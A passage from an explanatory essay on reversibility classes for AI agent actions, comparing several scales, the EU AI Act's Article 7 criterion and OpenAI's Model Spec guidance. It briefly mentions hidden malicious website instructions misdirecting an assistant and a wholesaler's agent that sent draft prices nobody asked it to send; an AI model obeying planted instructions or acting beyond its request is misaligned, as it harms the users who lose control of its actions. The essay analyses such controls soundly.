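Under this rule, the criterion has little effect. The Commission can add a use to the list only if it could harm health and safety or have an adverse impact on fundamental rights. The rule counts all such outcomes as not easily reversible, whatever technical solutions exist, so the result is the same for every harm that could put a use on the list. The result can vary only for other outcomes, which aren't enough to put a use on the list.

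The Act has separate criteria for whether a person can override the system, how many people it might affect, and what legal remedies exist. The Commission therefore has more to consider than a single reversibility label, even though that label is largely settled in advance.

### Guidance for the model itself

An operator can enforce a class from outside the model by blocking a call until someone approves it. Companies also publish guidance on how the model should decide for itself, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) describes how an assistant may pursue the wrong aim because it has misunderstood the user or because someone has hidden malicious instructions on a website. The Model Spec advises the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask when appropriate. An assistant may also understand the task but carry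 it out badly, in which case controlling side effects can limit the damage.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent often has to fill in details the user left out while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

The wholesaler's agent was asked only to draft next quarter's prices. It assumed that someone wanted them sent, and by this guidance it should have checked, even if it could have recalled every email. Reversibility classes don't account for doubts about what the user wants. But an agent can ask about an assumption only if it notices that it is making one, while an approval rule for outgoing email applies whether or not the agent notices. The two methods can be used together, and Waghmare and Sufi present their classes as an addition to other checks.

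### What each scale records

The scales leave out much of what the earlier measures were designed to capture. None gives the probability that a reversal would succeed, which is the only thing measured by the degree of reversibility. Nor do they limit the total cost of reversal, as a *k*-bounded budget does, or score how much each undo step loses, as POLAR does. The table shows what each label or its accompanying record contains.

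| Scale | Earlier state | Consequences | Cost | Time | Probability of reversal | Reversing party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 to R4 | Yes, for R1 | Yes, especially disclosure | Must be limited and predictable for R2 | Optional note of the reversal window | No | Yes, the principal |
| I, R, K and X | Yes, for R | Only whether the result is acceptable under the new instructions | A prohibitive cost means X | No | No | The agent, by assumption |
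| Canada's impact levels | No | Yes, for people, organisations and ecosystems | No | Duration of the impact | No | No |
| Reversibility criterion in Article 7 | No | Yes, with a fixed answer for some harms | Only as part of "easily" | Only as part of "easily" | No | No |
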